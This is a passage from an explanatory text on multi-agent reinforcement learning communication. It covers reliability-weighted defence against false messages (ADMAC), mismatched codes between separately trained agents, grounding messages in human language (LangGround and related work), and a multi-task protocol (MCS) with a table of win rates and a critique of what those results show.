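In ADMAC, each message adds to the receiver's preference for each action, and a reliability score between 0 and 1 scales its contribution. Suppose a car has a preference of 1 for braking and 0 for driving on. An honest message adds 2 to braking and a false one adds 5 to driving on. With full trust in both, the totals are 3 and 5, and the car drives on with probability 0.88. With scores of 0.9 for the honest message and 0.1 for the false one, the totals are 2.8 and 0.5, and the car brakes with probability 0.91. The defence works only if the scores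 are right, and the receiver calculates them from the message and its own experience. When a message describes something the receiver cannot see, the receiver has little to check it against.

### A partner with a different code

A newcomer can cause the same kind of failure without any fault or bad intention. Two teams in the tiger problem that learn to use the symbols A and B may settle on opposite codes, because a team earns the same whether A means "left" or "right". If an agent from one team joins an agent from the other, each misreads the other's report. When they have heard the same sound, both listen. When they have heard different sounds, each believes that they agree, and they open different doors:

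0.58 × (−2) + 0.42 × (−100) = **−43.2**

Both agents would have earned +4.5 within their own teams. With eight symbols for eight meanings, there are 40,320 equally good codes, so separately trained teams will almost never learn the same one.

One solution is to base the code on something that outsiders already share. In LangGround, Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, use human language for this purpose:

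1. Agents controlled by a large language model play the task through a text interface. They choose actions and write messages to each other.
2. The researchers record each observation and action together with the sentence that the language model wrote, and convert the sentence into a vector that represents its meaning.
3. Reinforcement-learning agents then train on the task, with gates and averaged messages as in IC3Net. An additional term in the training loss, 1 − cos(c, c_h), pulls an agent's message c towards the vector c_h of the sentence recorded for the same observation and action.
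4. To translate a message into English, the system looks for the recorded sentence with the closest vector.

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, so the additional loss is 0.04. If the records contain no matching observation and action, the additional loss has no effect, and the agent has to generalise from similar situations.

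Li and colleagues report that the additional term did not reduce task performance and that the agents learned to communicate sooner. They also report that the agents could communicate with team-mates they had not trained with, and in situations missing from the records.

The agents learn what to say from the language model's recorded sentences, but the model's prompts include no instructions about how to coordinate. Those sentences may therefore leave out something the team needs, in which case the reward pulls the agents' messages away from them. Agents that share a language may also have different plans. In the tiger problem, a newcomer may understand "I heard left" and still open a door when its partner expects it to listen.

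Other systems use human language or concepts. The agents in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* learn to describe their observations in words, and they worked better with new partners than agents that had invented their own code. *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compresses messages into discrete symbols and uses data from a language model to align the symbols with human concepts. An additional training goal encourages all agents to use the symbols consistently.

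People can also learn the agents' code. Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, compared prototype symbols with one-hot symbols. Prototypes are learned vectors, so some are more alike than others, while one-hot symbols are all equally different. Human partners learned the prototypes faster and better.

### One protocol for several tasks

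Protocols can also fail when the task changes. If a message lists everything the sender sees, its length depends on the number of units in the task, and a network built for messages of one length cannot process messages of another.

*Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2026) proposes MCS, in which each message consists of ten numbers. Each agent encodes the units it can see with a transformer and averages the results into a message. An attention score determines which messages get through, and the receiver's recurrent network reads them one at a time, so the number of messages can vary. During training, another network learns to predict the senders' actions from their messages, which encourages messages that reveal what the sender is about to do.

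The table compares average win rates in percent over each group of tasks. The best rival differs between groups, but none of these rivals exchanges messages:

| Group of tasks | MCS | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting objects, two agents | 98 | 99 |
| Collecting objects, three agents | 98 | 83 |
| StarCraft, marines | 68 | 69 |
| StarCraft, stalkers and zealots | 91 | 41 |
| Football | 78 | 67 |

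MCS trained on all the tasks in a group at once and was tested on those same tasks. The results show that one protocol can serve several tasks with different numbers of agents, but they don't show whether it works on tasks the agents haven't trained on.

The results also don't show how much of the gain comes from communication. The rival systems use different networks from MCS, and Zhu and colleagues removed parts of MCS's communication system but never trained it without messages. In the marine battles, MCS only matched the best rival and tended to do better when it blocked more of its messages. The two other communicating systems were probably poorly trained, because they won almost no battles in most groups, including easy battles that non-communicating agents nearly always won.
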